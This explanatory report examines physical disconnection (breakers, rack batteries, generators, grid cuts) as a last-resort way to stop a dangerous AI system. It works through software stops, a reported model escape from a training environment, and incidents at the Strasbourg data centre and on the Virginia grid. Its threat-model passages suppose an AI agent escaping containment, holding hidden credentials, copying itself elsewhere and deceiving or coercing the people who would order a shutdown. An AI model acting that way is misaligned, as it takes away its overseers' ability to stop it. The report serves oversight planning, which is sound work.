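# Physical disconnection as a last-resort way to stop AI systems

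## What is physical disconnection, and how does it differ from a software stop?

Physical disconnection means stopping or isolating computers by cutting their power or network links in hardware, for example by opening a breaker, pulling a cable or switching off a rack of servers. In AI safety, it is a last resort for when an AI system is doing harm and the people responsible for it can no longer stop it with a software stop, the ordinary method. In a software stop, one program ends another program's job or refuses its requests while the machines stay on. People use the phrase "kill switch" for both.

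Physical disconnection would be a last resort in a situation usually called loss of control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, follows the research organisation RAND in defining this as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The paper distinguishes loss of control from misuse by a person and from ordinary system failure, because in both of those cases the authorities can order an owner to act.

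### What there is to disconnect

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, defines an AI model as a program that turns inputs into outputs. It defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. Both definitions leave out the hardware, which is what physical disconnection acts on.

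A large model consists mostly of its weights, a long list of numbers produced by training. The weights sit in files on storage drives, and anyone with access can copy them like any other file. The stored files compute nothing by themselves. Running the model, called inference, requires copying the weights into the memory of accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs built for the calculations that AI models need. A large model usually needs several accelerators. Scheduling programs decide which job runs on which chips, and often restart a job on other machines when one fails. If the system is an agent, one that plans and acts over many steps, other programs pass the model's output to tools such as a web browser and feed the results back in. All of this equipment turns electricity into heat, so the cooling has to run too. Network links carry requests in and answers and actions out.

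Someone who wants to stop the system could end the job, block its access to the model, delete the weights, cut the electricity or unplug the network. Only the last two count as physical disconnection. A power cut erases the working copy of the model in accelerator memory, but the original file remains because storage drives keep their contents without electricity.

### How a software stop works

A current example is OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research machines and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) describes the process. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model under training. If they find something that warrants a stop, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time that job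 requests inference, the inference engine (the program that runs the model) checks the job's permission, finds it marked as terminated, and rejects the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the authorisation step, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engine rejects all such requests until the service returns.

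This is a good design. Unlike a breaker, it can stop one job without disturbing the neighbouring jobs, so a false alarm does little harm. But every step relies on a program, and each program has to work. Refusing by default protects against a failure of Control Room itself, but not obviously against a fault in the inference engine that does the refusing.

Software stops do fail. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown did not happen. The run went on for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, and OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models. Nothing in TechSpot's account suggests that the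 model had blocked its own shutdown. So one need not imagine a cunning machine to want a second way of stopping things that shares no code with the first. (One should also admit that a manual stop was enough here.)

### Three aims under one name

The term "kill switch" is confusing partly because it covers three different aims. One is to halt computation, so that the processors do no further work for the system. Another is to isolate the system, which may keep computing but can no longer reach anything outside. The third is to prevent a restart, whether on the same machines or from a copy of the weights elsewhere.

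The available methods achieve these aims in different combinations. Cutting a server's power halts it and also isolates it, since a machine without power can't send anything. It does little to prevent a restart, because the weights are still on the drive, perhaps along with a checkpoint (a saved state from which the job can resume). Unplugging the network isolates the machine but leaves the computation running. A software stop like Control Room halts a single job but leaves the hardware ready for the next one, which could be the same job under a new identifier if nobody has fixed the cause.

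Legislation also blurs the aims. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to maintain the technical capability to stop inference, terminate users' access, suspend particular accounts and "shut down" the technology. Stopping inference is a halt, while terminating access isolates the system from its customers, though not necessarily from anything else. The bill doesn't define "shut down". It would also require a company under an emergency order to preserve the model's weights, which makes sense for investigators and keeps a restart possible. Its milder measures include slowing the model down and moving dependent operations to an earlier version. The German broadcaster DW described the idea as disabling or throttling technical processes rather than throwing a physical switch. That seems right, since a company could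 probably meet most of these requirements without physically disconnecting anything.

### What cutting the power guarantees

The case for physical disconnection is that a processor can't run any instructions without power, even if its software is faulty, hijacked, deceptive or far more capable than its operators. Cutting a network link gives a similar but weaker guarantee. A severed cable carries no traffic, but the machine may have another cable or a radio.

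The guarantee holds for a particular processor while its power is off. It does not ensure that people can find the right machines, cut power to all of them, and keep them off. Finding them may be hard because, as Colgan and colleagues point out, a model needs much less computing power to run than to train. Many modest, inconspicuous buildings could therefore host a system that only a few very large ones could have trained. Cutting power is harder when a building has its own backup supply. Keeping the machines off is of limited use if copies are already running at other sites.

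Song and colleagues use "off switch" for any mechanism that effectively shuts a system down, and they give several reasons why shutdown is difficult. The system may be spread over many places. It may be doing something critical, such as driving, that another system has to take over. It may also act to prevent people from shutting it down. Cutting the power mainly addresses this last problem, and only when the system resists through software. The system could still persuade a technician to leave the breaker alone.

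### The ladder of responses

Colgan and colleagues arrange the options for the United States in six steps, with grid disconnection last because it is the least precise and most costly response.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, or revoking credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds accounts, tokens or credentials that no human knows about |
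| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on infrastructure outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, the operator of a shared data centre | Many private parties must act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
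| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

The ladder sorts responses by how drastic they are and who carries them out, not by whether they use software or hardware. Monitoring and model shutdown are done in software. An internet carrier could cut a customer off by unplugging a line or by changing a router's settings, but only unplugging the line is physical disconnection in the strict sense. A data centre operator could likewise shut a facility down from a console or at the breakers. An operator at the breakers, on the fourth rung, can disconnect the batteries and generators as well as the grid supply. A utility, on the sixth rung, controls only the grid supply, so the most drastic response on the ladder is not the most effective way to remove power from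 a chip.

Every rung above the first also depends on somebody noticing a problem, and the evidence on monitoring is mixed. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported a test of Anthropic's monitoring, from the period of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, that used 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks were not caught in any of the ten trials, and only eight were caught in every trial. The test shows that monitors can fail to raise an alarm, but the figures are a poor guide to everyday detection rates because the attacks were built to be hard to spot and Anthropic has since released newer models.

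Colgan and colleagues describe four ways in which the earlier rungs could all fail and leave only disconnection from the grid. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, it may be unable to act, the system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. They argue that these failures are not independent, since a capable system could cause them by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. An adversarial system would be trying to do this.

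Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately undramatic hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased space in a colocation data centre, where several customers keep their computers in one operator's building. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while the firm's own logs show nothing unusual. The original developer cannot shut the agent down, because the licence gives it no operational control over the adapted version or the hardware. Revoking credentials also fails, because no complete list of them exists. Colgan and colleagues chose these details so that gentler responses would fail, but the case still shows where disconnection would be most useful, which is against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that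 someone can identify. They suggest that in a civilisational emergency, people might quickly disregard the legal and organisational obstacles. They also concede that disconnection is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order.

### Is there a switch at all?

Researchers disagree about how well the word "switch" describes this. In September 2026, Hall asked several of them about it for the Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?* Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, gave the most favourable answer. Vermeer said a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." That assumes the defenders know where the system is running. Vermeer called a global cut-off "an almost impossible thing to do", but thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

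*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers how to respond to a dangerous system that has already spread around the world. The options it examines are very different from unplugging a machine: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools deployed against the rogue system.

Others interviewed for the same article object to the idea of a single kill switch. Mark Nitzberg, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, said that one big switch can stop all the machines in a factory, but for AI such a switch is still more an aspiration than a reality. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to speak of "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and thinks companies that haven't settled their policies in advance "have no prayer" of making it work. Dylan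 Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the idea of a single kill switch "reductive" because the technologies involved are so interconnected. Axios similarly wrote that there is "no single plug to pull", because companies can turn off individual servers but strong systems run across many.

The critics seem to disagree little with Vermeer about the engineering. Vermeer claims that cutting off a machine works when its location is known, and none of them denies this. Kahana is talking about the organisation that has to do it, and Baker about a system with no clear boundary at which to disconnect it. Vermeer also shares the worry about people, telling Hall that companies' incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch if you had one". If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the online companion to a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, relies on much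 the same point, that the models run in corporate data centres and companies do not like shutting down systems that bring in revenue.

People still disagree about whether the local case is the one that matters. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that AI capabilities could jump past an unforeseen threshold, so that people grasp how powerful a system is only when it is too late. On that view, faster ways of shutting down servers or data centres "may be a minor palliative". The objection is fair if the system has already spread, but it is weaker for an incident like OpenAI's in September, where the run was on the company's own machines, someone had acknowledged the alarm within minutes, and a working cut-off could have saved two and a half hours.

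## What happens inside a data centre when the power is cut?

Engineers design data centres to keep running if any single connection breaks. Electricity passes through a series of devices before it reaches an accelerator chip, and several of them store energy. A cut stops the chips only if nothing after that point can power them instead, so where the cut is made matters.

### From the substation to the chip

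A large site takes its electricity at high voltage through a substation. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* uses 35,000 volts as its example. Transformers reduce this to about 415 volts, and switchgear (cabinets of large circuit breakers) distributes it to parts of the building. A transfer switch lets the site change from the grid to its own generators. The generators take a little while to start, so a UPS (uninterruptible power supply) provides power from batteries until they are running.

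The French industrial accident bureau's report on a data centre fire in Strasbourg, *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (BEA-RI, 2022), describes a common type of uninterruptible power supply (UPS). A rectifier turns the incoming alternating current into direct current, which keeps the batteries charged and feeds an inverter. The inverter turns the direct current back into clean alternating current for the servers. Because the batteries are connected between the rectifier and the inverter, the servers keep receiving power without a break when the incoming supply is cut.

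Distribution units and overhead busways carry the 415-volt supply from the UPS to the racks. Power supplies in each rack convert it to direct current at roughly 50 volts and feed a busbar, a thick metal bar that the rack's computer trays plug into. Each tray lowers the voltage again for its chips. Many racks take two feeds from separate UPS systems, so that maintenance on one doesn't stop the machines.

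| Where the circuit opens | What can still feed the chips | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | UPS batteries, then generators | As long as the generators have fuel |
| UPS input, with the generators also cut off | UPS batteries | Minutes (about 20 at Strasbourg) |
| One UPS output or distribution unit | A second feed, if the rack has one | Indefinitely |
| Every feed to a rack with its own batteries | The rack batteries | Roughly 90 seconds to 4 minutes |
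| Every feed to a rack without batteries | Charge in the rack's power supplies | Tens of milliseconds |
| Between the busbar and a tray | Small capacitors on the tray | A few milliseconds at most |

Cooling pumps and fans often run on separate circuits from the racks. A cut that stops a row of racks may therefore leave the cooling on, and a badly placed cut can stop the cooling while the racks keep running.

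### Batteries in the rack

Opening every breaker that feeds a rack no longer stops it immediately if the rack has its own batteries. Delta's *Battery Backup System*, a product page for a battery shelf that connects to the busbar, lists an output of 33 kW for 90 seconds, or 24 kW for four minutes, after six years of ageing. The Open Rack standard, a shared design for data centre racks, calls for 15 kW for four minutes, according to Analog Devices' *Smart Battery Backup for Uninterrupted Energy Part 1*. Four of Delta's shelves could keep a 130 kW rack computing for 90 seconds after its external power was cut.

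These batteries take over automatically, whether a storm cuts the power or a person opens the breaker on purpose. According to Advanced Energy's datasheet for a high-power rack supply, *Open Rack V3 5.5 kW 50 V HPR PSU* (2026), the supply takes 4 to 5 milliseconds to confirm the loss of alternating current, then signals the batteries to discharge. *Open Rack V3 48V PSU Specification* (Keyhani, Shapiro and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier design in which a drop in voltage serves as the signal. Once a supply has spent half its stored energy, it lowers its output by 3 volts and the battery takes over. If a supply has to shut down because its input voltage is out of range, it first lowers its output by 3 volts and waits 6 milliseconds for the battery to take over.

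This is why a cut has to be made downstream of every battery. In a rack with its own batteries, someone must open the feeds and also switch off or pull out the battery modules, or unplug the trays from the busbar. Unless the designers have wired the battery shelves to a common cut-off, that means walking from rack to rack. Alternatively, staff can open all the feeds and wait until the batteries run down, since they can't recharge from a dead supply. Four minutes is probably tolerable in many emergencies, though it is about seven times the longest delay in OpenAI's Control Room.

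NVIDIA also plans to change the layout by distributing direct current at 800 volts through the whole building, with capacitors close to the racks and large batteries at the grid connection. It says one advantage is that designers can put storage wherever it is most useful. Anyone planning a cut-off would then have more places to check for stored energy. Direct current is also harder to interrupt than alternating current, which falls to zero many times a second and so helps a breaker put out the arc between its contacts. An 800-volt system needs breakers made to interrupt direct current at that voltage.

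### How fast the chips stop

Suppose the batteries are out of the way and the last breaker opens. The power supplies still hold some charge in their capacitors, and the time this lasts is the carry-over time. Advanced Energy specifies at least 20 milliseconds at full load. Supermicro, a server maker, lists an operating power of 125 to 135 kW for a rack of 72 NVIDIA Blackwell accelerators, so 130 kW is a fair figure to work with. Energy is power multiplied by time:

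130,000 watts × 0.020 seconds = 2,600 joules, or 2.6 kJ

That much energy would warm a cup of water by two or three degrees. Four of Delta's battery shelves, each supplying 33 kW for 90 seconds, would deliver about 12 million joules, more than 4,000 times as much.

The 2.6 kJ is a low estimate. Supermicro's rack has eight shelves of six supplies, about twice as many as its power draw requires. If all of them share the load, each runs at around half its capacity and its charge lasts about twice as long, or 40 milliseconds. Other supplies keep running for less time after the power is cut. Supermicro's *PWS-3K04A-1R 3000W 1U Redundant Power Supply Specification* (2021) gives 12 milliseconds at three-quarters load for an ordinary server unit.

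Newer racks draw more power and also store more energy. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for NVIDIA's 2026 rack at 227 kW, and a rack drawing that much power uses about 4.5 kJ in 20 milliseconds. But NVIDIA has been adding capacitors to smooth out the sudden swings in demand that AI training causes. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* puts the previous generation's storage at 65 joules per accelerator, or about 4.7 kJ per rack. NVIDIA writes that the new rack stores 400 joules per accelerator, or 28.8 kJ for all 72.

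NVIDIA fitted these capacitors to steady the load on the grid, and they may not be full when the breaker opens. If all their energy reached the chips, the new rack would have about 33 kJ, enough to run at full power for roughly 0.15 seconds. In that time, a model producing 100 tokens (word fragments) a second would generate about 15 more. Chips idling at 30% of full power could run for half a second on the same energy, but they would do little computing, and either delay is short enough to count as immediate for stopping an AI system.

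### What a cut destroys and what it leaves

A power cut erases the servers' working memory, including the running copy of the model's weights, any unfinished calculations and the text the model was processing. NVIDIA lists 20.7 terabytes of this memory on the accelerators in its 2026 rack and another 54 terabytes attached to the ordinary processors. A training job also loses any progress since its last checkpoint. If it saves every half hour, it loses 15 minutes of work on average and 30 at most.

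The drives keep the weights, earlier checkpoints and any files an agent has written, such as notes on its progress. A file that was being saved when the power was cut may be damaged, but well-designed software keeps the old checkpoint until the new one is complete.

Some of the model's short-term state may survive as well, so an agent may not lose its record of what it was doing. While a model produces text, it stores intermediate results in a "KV cache" to avoid reprocessing everything for each new word. This cache used to sit mostly in accelerator memory. NVIDIA has introduced a layer of shared flash storage for it, which keeps its contents without electricity, so that sessions and agents can reuse the cache later. However, the cache is meant to be temporary, and a restarted system might not be able to find the pieces.

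### Restart and lock-out

When the power returns, most of the equipment comes back on by itself. Keyhani and colleagues require a power supply to recover automatically after an outage. Advanced Energy's unit restores its output 1 to 5 seconds after the current returns, or up to 8.5 seconds if the rack batteries are discharging, with a random delay so that the racks don't all start at once. A firmware setting then determines whether each server stays off, turns on or returns to its previous state. Operators of large fleets have good reason to choose automatic restart, because otherwise staff might have to turn on thousands of servers by hand. Once the servers restart, their operating systems load, the scheduling program finds the unfinished job, and the job resumes from its latest checkpoint.

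Opening a breaker for a minute and closing it again therefore does little more than reboot the system. It can even undo a more deliberate shutdown. Advanced Energy's power supplies accept an emergency-off command that latches off all the units in a shelf, and switching the alternating current off and on again clears the latch. An electrician could do this without knowing what the latch was for.

Electricians use lock-out to prevent a circuit from being switched back on while they work. The worker opens the breaker, padlocks it so that it can't close, attaches a tag with a name on it, keeps the key and then tests that the circuit is dead. Some breakers can also close on a remote command, and the lock has to block that too. For a whole data centre, BEA-RI describes the equivalent as shutting off the main supply, disabling the generators and letting the batteries discharge. The generators have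 to be disabled because their controls start them as soon as the grid supply fails.

Lock-out prevents those machines from restarting until someone with a key comes to undo it, which seems valuable for a last resort. It doesn't affect copies elsewhere, and someone could still carry a drive out of the building.

### Emergency power off

For decades, many computer rooms have had a quicker method called emergency power off. This control, often a red button by the door, opens the breakers feeding the room and disconnects the UPS batteries. It is meant to protect people, especially firefighters about to spray water on electrical equipment.

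In the United States, the rules are in Article 645 of the National Electrical Code. Where the article applies, the room must have a way to disconnect all its electronic equipment and dedicated cooling, with controls that authorised staff and firefighters can reach in a fire. If there is a UPS in the room, the disconnection must also separate its battery from the load. Supplies of up to 750 volt-amperes are exempt, but a 33 kW rack battery is more than forty times that size, so it would be odd to treat it as exempt. However, an older shut-off button that opens only the alternating-current breakers would leave the chips running on the rack batteries.

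Article 645 requires the emergency cut-off as a condition of using its easier wiring rules, for instance for cables under a raised floor. A designer who follows the ordinary wiring rules instead can usually leave the button out. Recent editions of the code also let some critical sites replace it with an approved shutdown procedure, provided that qualified staff are always available to meet the emergency services.

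Operators tend to welcome these exceptions. They spend heavily on duplicate feeds, batteries and generators so that no single fault can shut down the room, but the button required by the code can shut it down with one press. People sometimes press it by accident. In January 2005 the blogging site LiveJournal went offline after someone pressed the emergency button at the Seattle data centre that housed its servers. Its staff then had to check and repair databases before restoring the site. To prevent accidental presses, operators add covers, alarms and warning signs, which are sensible but slow down anyone who needs to use the button.

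A power cut-off can also fail to work when it is needed. Herbert (2021), in *OVH datacenter SBG2 in Strasbourg on fire*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, recalled a data centre fire in which the system that should have cut the power when the sprinklers discharged did not work. The breakers stayed live despite serious short circuits. This is one engineer's recollection, so it is weak evidence. But a cut-off that interrupts everything is hard to test on a working site, so some may have hidden faults.

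### The Strasbourg fire

The fire at the French hosting company OVHcloud on 10 March 2021 is a well-documented case of people struggling to turn off a data centre urgently. It broke out almost simultaneously in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and its batteries, which were in separate rooms of a building called SBG2. The fire injured nobody but destroyed SBG2 and part of the neighbouring building. BEA-RI, the French agency that investigates industrial accidents, reconstructed the timings.

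| Time | Event | Minutes after the order |
|---|---|---|
| 00:35 | Fire alarm sounds | |
| 00:58 | Order to cut the site's power | 0 |
| 01:13 | OVHcloud cuts the backup supplies of SBG2 | 15 |
| 01:28 | OVHcloud cuts the backup supplies of the other three buildings | 30 |
| 01:50 | Grid operator cuts the supply at a substation upstream | 52 |
| 02:14 | Current still present in SBG2, now fully ablaze | 76 |
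| 03:28 | No current anywhere on the site | 150 |

BEA-RI estimates that the site became electrically safe at about 02:30, roughly an hour before the last entry in its chronology. Making the site safe therefore took between one and a half and two and a half hours from the order. TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire*, drawing on the fire service's report, gives two hours and adds that firefighters found electric arcs more than a metre long around the door of the power room.

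The site had no main cut-off that was easy to reach in a fire, and its local substations stood close to the burning building. The grid operator's staff first declined to work on the substation feeding SBG2 because it belonged to the customer, and by the time they arrived the fire had made that work impossible anyway. They instead switched off the upstream substation remotely, 23 minutes after reaching the site. Meanwhile, OVHcloud's staff had to disable the generators, which would otherwise have started as soon as the grid supply was cut. The batteries ran out last. Nobody on the scene knew precisely how long they would last, and BEA-RI estimates that they lasted around 20 minutes after the other supplies had gone.

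BEA-RI concluded that a data centre needs to be able to isolate itself from the grid without waiting for an outside company. It also observed that duplicate supplies and generators can hinder the emergency services when there is no prepared procedure and no simple way to disable them.

In one respect, cutting the power during the Strasbourg fire was harder than it would be in an AI emergency, because smoke and flames kept people away from switches they could otherwise have reached. In other respects it was easier. Everyone could see the danger and agreed that the power had to go off, and nothing was trying to keep it on. The site was also small by present standards. Its registered generator capacity in 2016, before it expanded, was 12.5 megawatts, while developers now plan AI campuses of several gigawatts. The delays came mostly from missing equipment and missing plans, which an operator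 can fix in advance.

OVHcloud has apparently fixed some of these problems. In its reply to the investigators, OVH (2022) described clearer electrical documents for firefighters and new procedures for cutting the power quickly. It was also working on remote cut-offs for separate zones, so that an emergency in one zone would not interrupt service to customers in the others. Zoned cut-offs would suit an AI incident too, because people will hesitate less to shut down one hall than the whole site.

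### Damage from a sudden cut

An operator might also hesitate for fear of wrecking very expensive hardware, though this fear seems exaggerated for the chips. Power draw in an AI rack jumps between about 30% and 100% within milliseconds during normal training, and NVIDIA builds the computing trays and internal wiring to tolerate such changes. A drop to zero is a larger change of the same kind. Malik (2026) reported in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* that batteries, generators and cooling systems were malfunctioning or wearing out far sooner than expected. Constant power swings cause this damage, and a single emergency cut would add very little to it.

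Cooling is a more serious worry. Chips stop producing heat when they lose power, so losing the pumps at the same moment does little harm. The danger is that the cooling stops while the chips keep running, for example on rack batteries after someone has cut everything upstream. A rack running at 227 kW would heat 100 litres of still water by about half a degree Celsius every second, and much less liquid than that sits against the chips. Accelerators slow down and then switch themselves off when they overheat, which should prevent most permanent damage but makes the stop disorderly. Microsoft had a mild version of this problem at a European data centre in September 2017, when a fire-suppression system went off by accident during maintenance and automatically shut down the air handling. Some servers overheated and shut down uncontrollably, and recovery took hours. It is safer to stop the chips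 before the cooling, or at the same time.

Restoring power can also damage equipment. In May 2017 British Airways lost its computer systems after an engineer disconnected a power supply at a data centre. The airline's parent company said the surge when the power returned did most of the damage. Current limits and staggered starts in modern power supplies reduce this danger, but they don't protect transformers and switchgear if someone restores power to a large building all at once.

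Cutting power to a large site can also disturb the grid. When a training job ends abruptly, NVIDIA's recent racks can deliberately keep their accelerators drawing power, then reduce the load at a rate the grid can handle. A high meter reading just after a software stop therefore doesn't prove that the job is still running. Opening a breaker skips this gradual reduction. The effect is trivial for one rack, but if hundreds of megawatts of demand disappear at once, power stations generate more than the grid needs, and other customers' voltage may spike or sag. An operator with a few minutes to spare would do better to open the breakers hall by hall.

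## Can a data centre be stopped by cutting its grid supply?

Cutting the grid supply usually can't stop a data centre within the first day or two. A utility can open the breaker that feeds the site, but the site's own batteries and generators then take over, as they would in any power cut. Colgan and colleagues therefore call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop" when a private firm won't shut down a dangerous system itself. How well it works depends mostly on how long the site can run on its own power.

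### How long a site can run alone

Suppose a site draws 100 MW, cooling included, and has five minutes of battery and enough fuel to run its generators for 48 hours. Real sites vary a good deal, but these are ordinary figures. The two supplies then hold:

100 MW × 5/60 hour = 8.3 MWh

100 MW × 48 hours = 4,800 MWh

The fuel tanks therefore hold nearly 600 times as much usable energy as the batteries. If no generator started, the site would stop within minutes. That is unlikely, because a 100 MW site needs about 40 generators of 2.5 MW each, and operators usually install spares. A few failures might cut power to one or two halls.

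Diesel is bulky, which gives the authorities some leverage. A large generator produces roughly 3.7 kWh from a litre, so the site burns about 27,000 litres an hour, or 1.3 million litres in 48 hours. A road tanker carries around 30,000 litres, so the site needs roughly one delivery an hour to keep running at full load past the second day. The backup has no fixed time limit as long as deliveries get through, but if the police turn the tankers away at the gate, the site loses power when its tanks run dry.

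The fuel lasts 48 hours at full load, but someone who wanted to keep a particular system running could switch off everything else. At 10 MW, the same fuel would last 20 days. That much power can run about 40 of NVIDIA's 2026 racks, or nearly 3,000 accelerators, far more than a single copy of a large model needs. Cutting the grid supply could therefore take weeks to stop the target system, while every other customer in the building would lose service on the first day.

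| Supply for the 100 MW site | Usable energy | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries only | 8.3 MWh | 5 minutes |
| Generators at full load, no refuelling | 4,800 MWh | 48 hours |
| Generators with the load cut to 10 MW, no refuelling | 4,800 MWh | 20 days |
| Generators with refuelling | No fixed limit | As long as about one tanker an hour arrives |
| Permanent gas plant on site | No fixed limit | As long as gas flows |

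Some sites have much less backup than this. A training run can resume from a checkpoint, so its owner may reasonably decide that generators for the training halls aren't worth the money. A grid cut would stop those halls within minutes. Halls that serve customers are more likely to have full backup, and an agent that is already doing harm is more likely to be running in one of them.

A permanent power plant on site protects a data centre from a grid cut more than extra diesel does. Developers who can't get a large grid connection quickly enough may build gas turbines on their own land, which leaves the utility with little or nothing to cut off. But a gas plant usually stores little fuel, so closing a valve on the pipeline could stop the turbines far sooner than a blockade would exhaust a diesel tank. A site that relied only on piped gas might therefore be easier to stop from outside than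 one with a grid connection and full diesel tanks, though the pipeline company would have to cut the supply instead of the utility. This advantage disappears if the site also has diesel in reserve. A site with a nuclear reactor would be the hardest to stop, since a reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings.

How the plant is connected also matters. Scott reports in *The Grid Just Told Data Centers It Might Pull the Plug* that Meta is funding at least a dozen gas plants, one of them big enough to power South Dakota. But a company can fund a plant without building it on the data centre's site. If the plant's output travels over the utility's lines, the utility can still cut off the data centre.

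### When data centres left the Virginia grid

Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, and in recent years many of them have accidentally disconnected from the grid at the same time. These events are the best available evidence of what would happen if a utility cut a data centre's grid supply.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic equipment switched the line off, then tried several times to switch it back on, which is normal practice because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another dip in voltage. The *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, records six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted no more than 66 milliseconds but reduced the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

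About 1,500 MW of load, all of it data centres, left the grid because the sites' own controls moved it to backup power, not because the utility's equipment disconnected it. NERC traced most of the loss to a setting used at many sites, which counts voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, switches the site to backup until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW left at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours. Some sites used a heavy flywheel instead of batteries, with a diesel engine that starts before the flywheel runs down. Staff usually have to reconnect those sites by hand too.

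A loss of similar size followed in February 2025, and a much bigger one on 22 July 2026. Scott's article gives the 2026 figure as 3.1 GW, but *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts it at about 3.8 GW. Wharton manages reliability engineering at PJM, which operates the grid across 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM had never seen a larger loss of this kind. At 07:56 that day, a conductor pulled out of its sleeve on a 230,000-volt line. Dominion, the local utility, thinks badly tightened bolts had made the joint overheat. Dominion's protective equipment cleared each fault within about 50 milliseconds, as designed.

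The data centres disconnected from the grid anyway, in two waves. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* puts the first at 2,970 MW. Losing that load raised the voltage across the area, which caused another 1,099 MW to switch to backup about a minute later. (The waves add up to more than the total, perhaps because some load had already returned.) PJM's operators cut generation and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, while the rules allow 30. The customers moved their load back to the grid within half an hour.

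These two events suggest that cutting the grid supply at a substation may not stop an AI system. Thousands of megawatts of computing equipment lost grid supply or disconnected from it within seconds, and backup systems picked up the load. The measurements come from the grid side, so they don't prove that every server kept running, and neither event lasted long enough to test the backup fuel supply. But POWER Magazine notes that the grid trouble doesn't appear as a problem in a data centre's own event log. Dominion also found that one data centre had fed current back into the faulted line, so a crew can't assume that a line is dead just because the utility has opened its end.

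### What a sudden loss does to the grid

When a large load suddenly disconnects, power stations briefly produce too much power, so their generators speed up and the frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz (Hz). Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. In 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and the voltage at 7% above normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks, which hold voltage up, to bring it back down. In 2026 the frequency reached 60.092 Hz.

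Frequency rose by about 0.03 Hz for each gigawatt of load lost in 2024, and slightly less in 2026. As a rough estimate, deliberately cutting off one 100 MW site should raise it by two or three thousandths of a hertz, which is trivial. Cutting off a 2 GW campus would have about the same effect as the 2024 event. Cutting off all of northern Virginia's data centres at once would be much more dangerous, since Dominion lists maximum loads of about 4,250 MW and 2,190 MW for the two main clusters (though they may not peak together).

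The estimate covers only frequency and assumes that the grid responds in proportion. Voltage is more local and could cause problems sooner. The second wave in 2026 is a warning, because an order to disconnect one group of sites could raise the voltage enough to make neighbouring sites disconnect too, even though the order didn't cover them.

Still, as with the halls of a single site, the danger is more a reason to cut the supply in stages than a reason not to cut it. The utility can warn the grid operator, let it turn down some power stations, and then disconnect the sites in blocks, which might take ten minutes. That delay makes almost no difference if the sites have two days of fuel, and would matter only for sites without backup. Reconnection needs the same care, as NERC warns that a large load returning all at once can also unbalance the grid.

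Regulators have treated these events as a growing reliability problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts 26 documented losses of load in Texas over two years. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for large computing sites. Both NERC and PJM submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM aims to make data centres stay connected through ordinary faults (PJM Inside Lines, 2026, *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events*). David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, called the present behaviour "unsustainable".

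Such rules would make the grid safer without making data centres easier to stop. Some sites could comply by changing the settings that make them disconnect from the grid so readily, and others may add storage. Scott describes a startup, ON.Energy, that puts a whole data centre behind a bank of batteries so that the grid sees a steady load. If a utility cut the supply to a site like that, there would be little effect until the batteries ran low, and then the generators would take over.

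### Existing rules for shedding load

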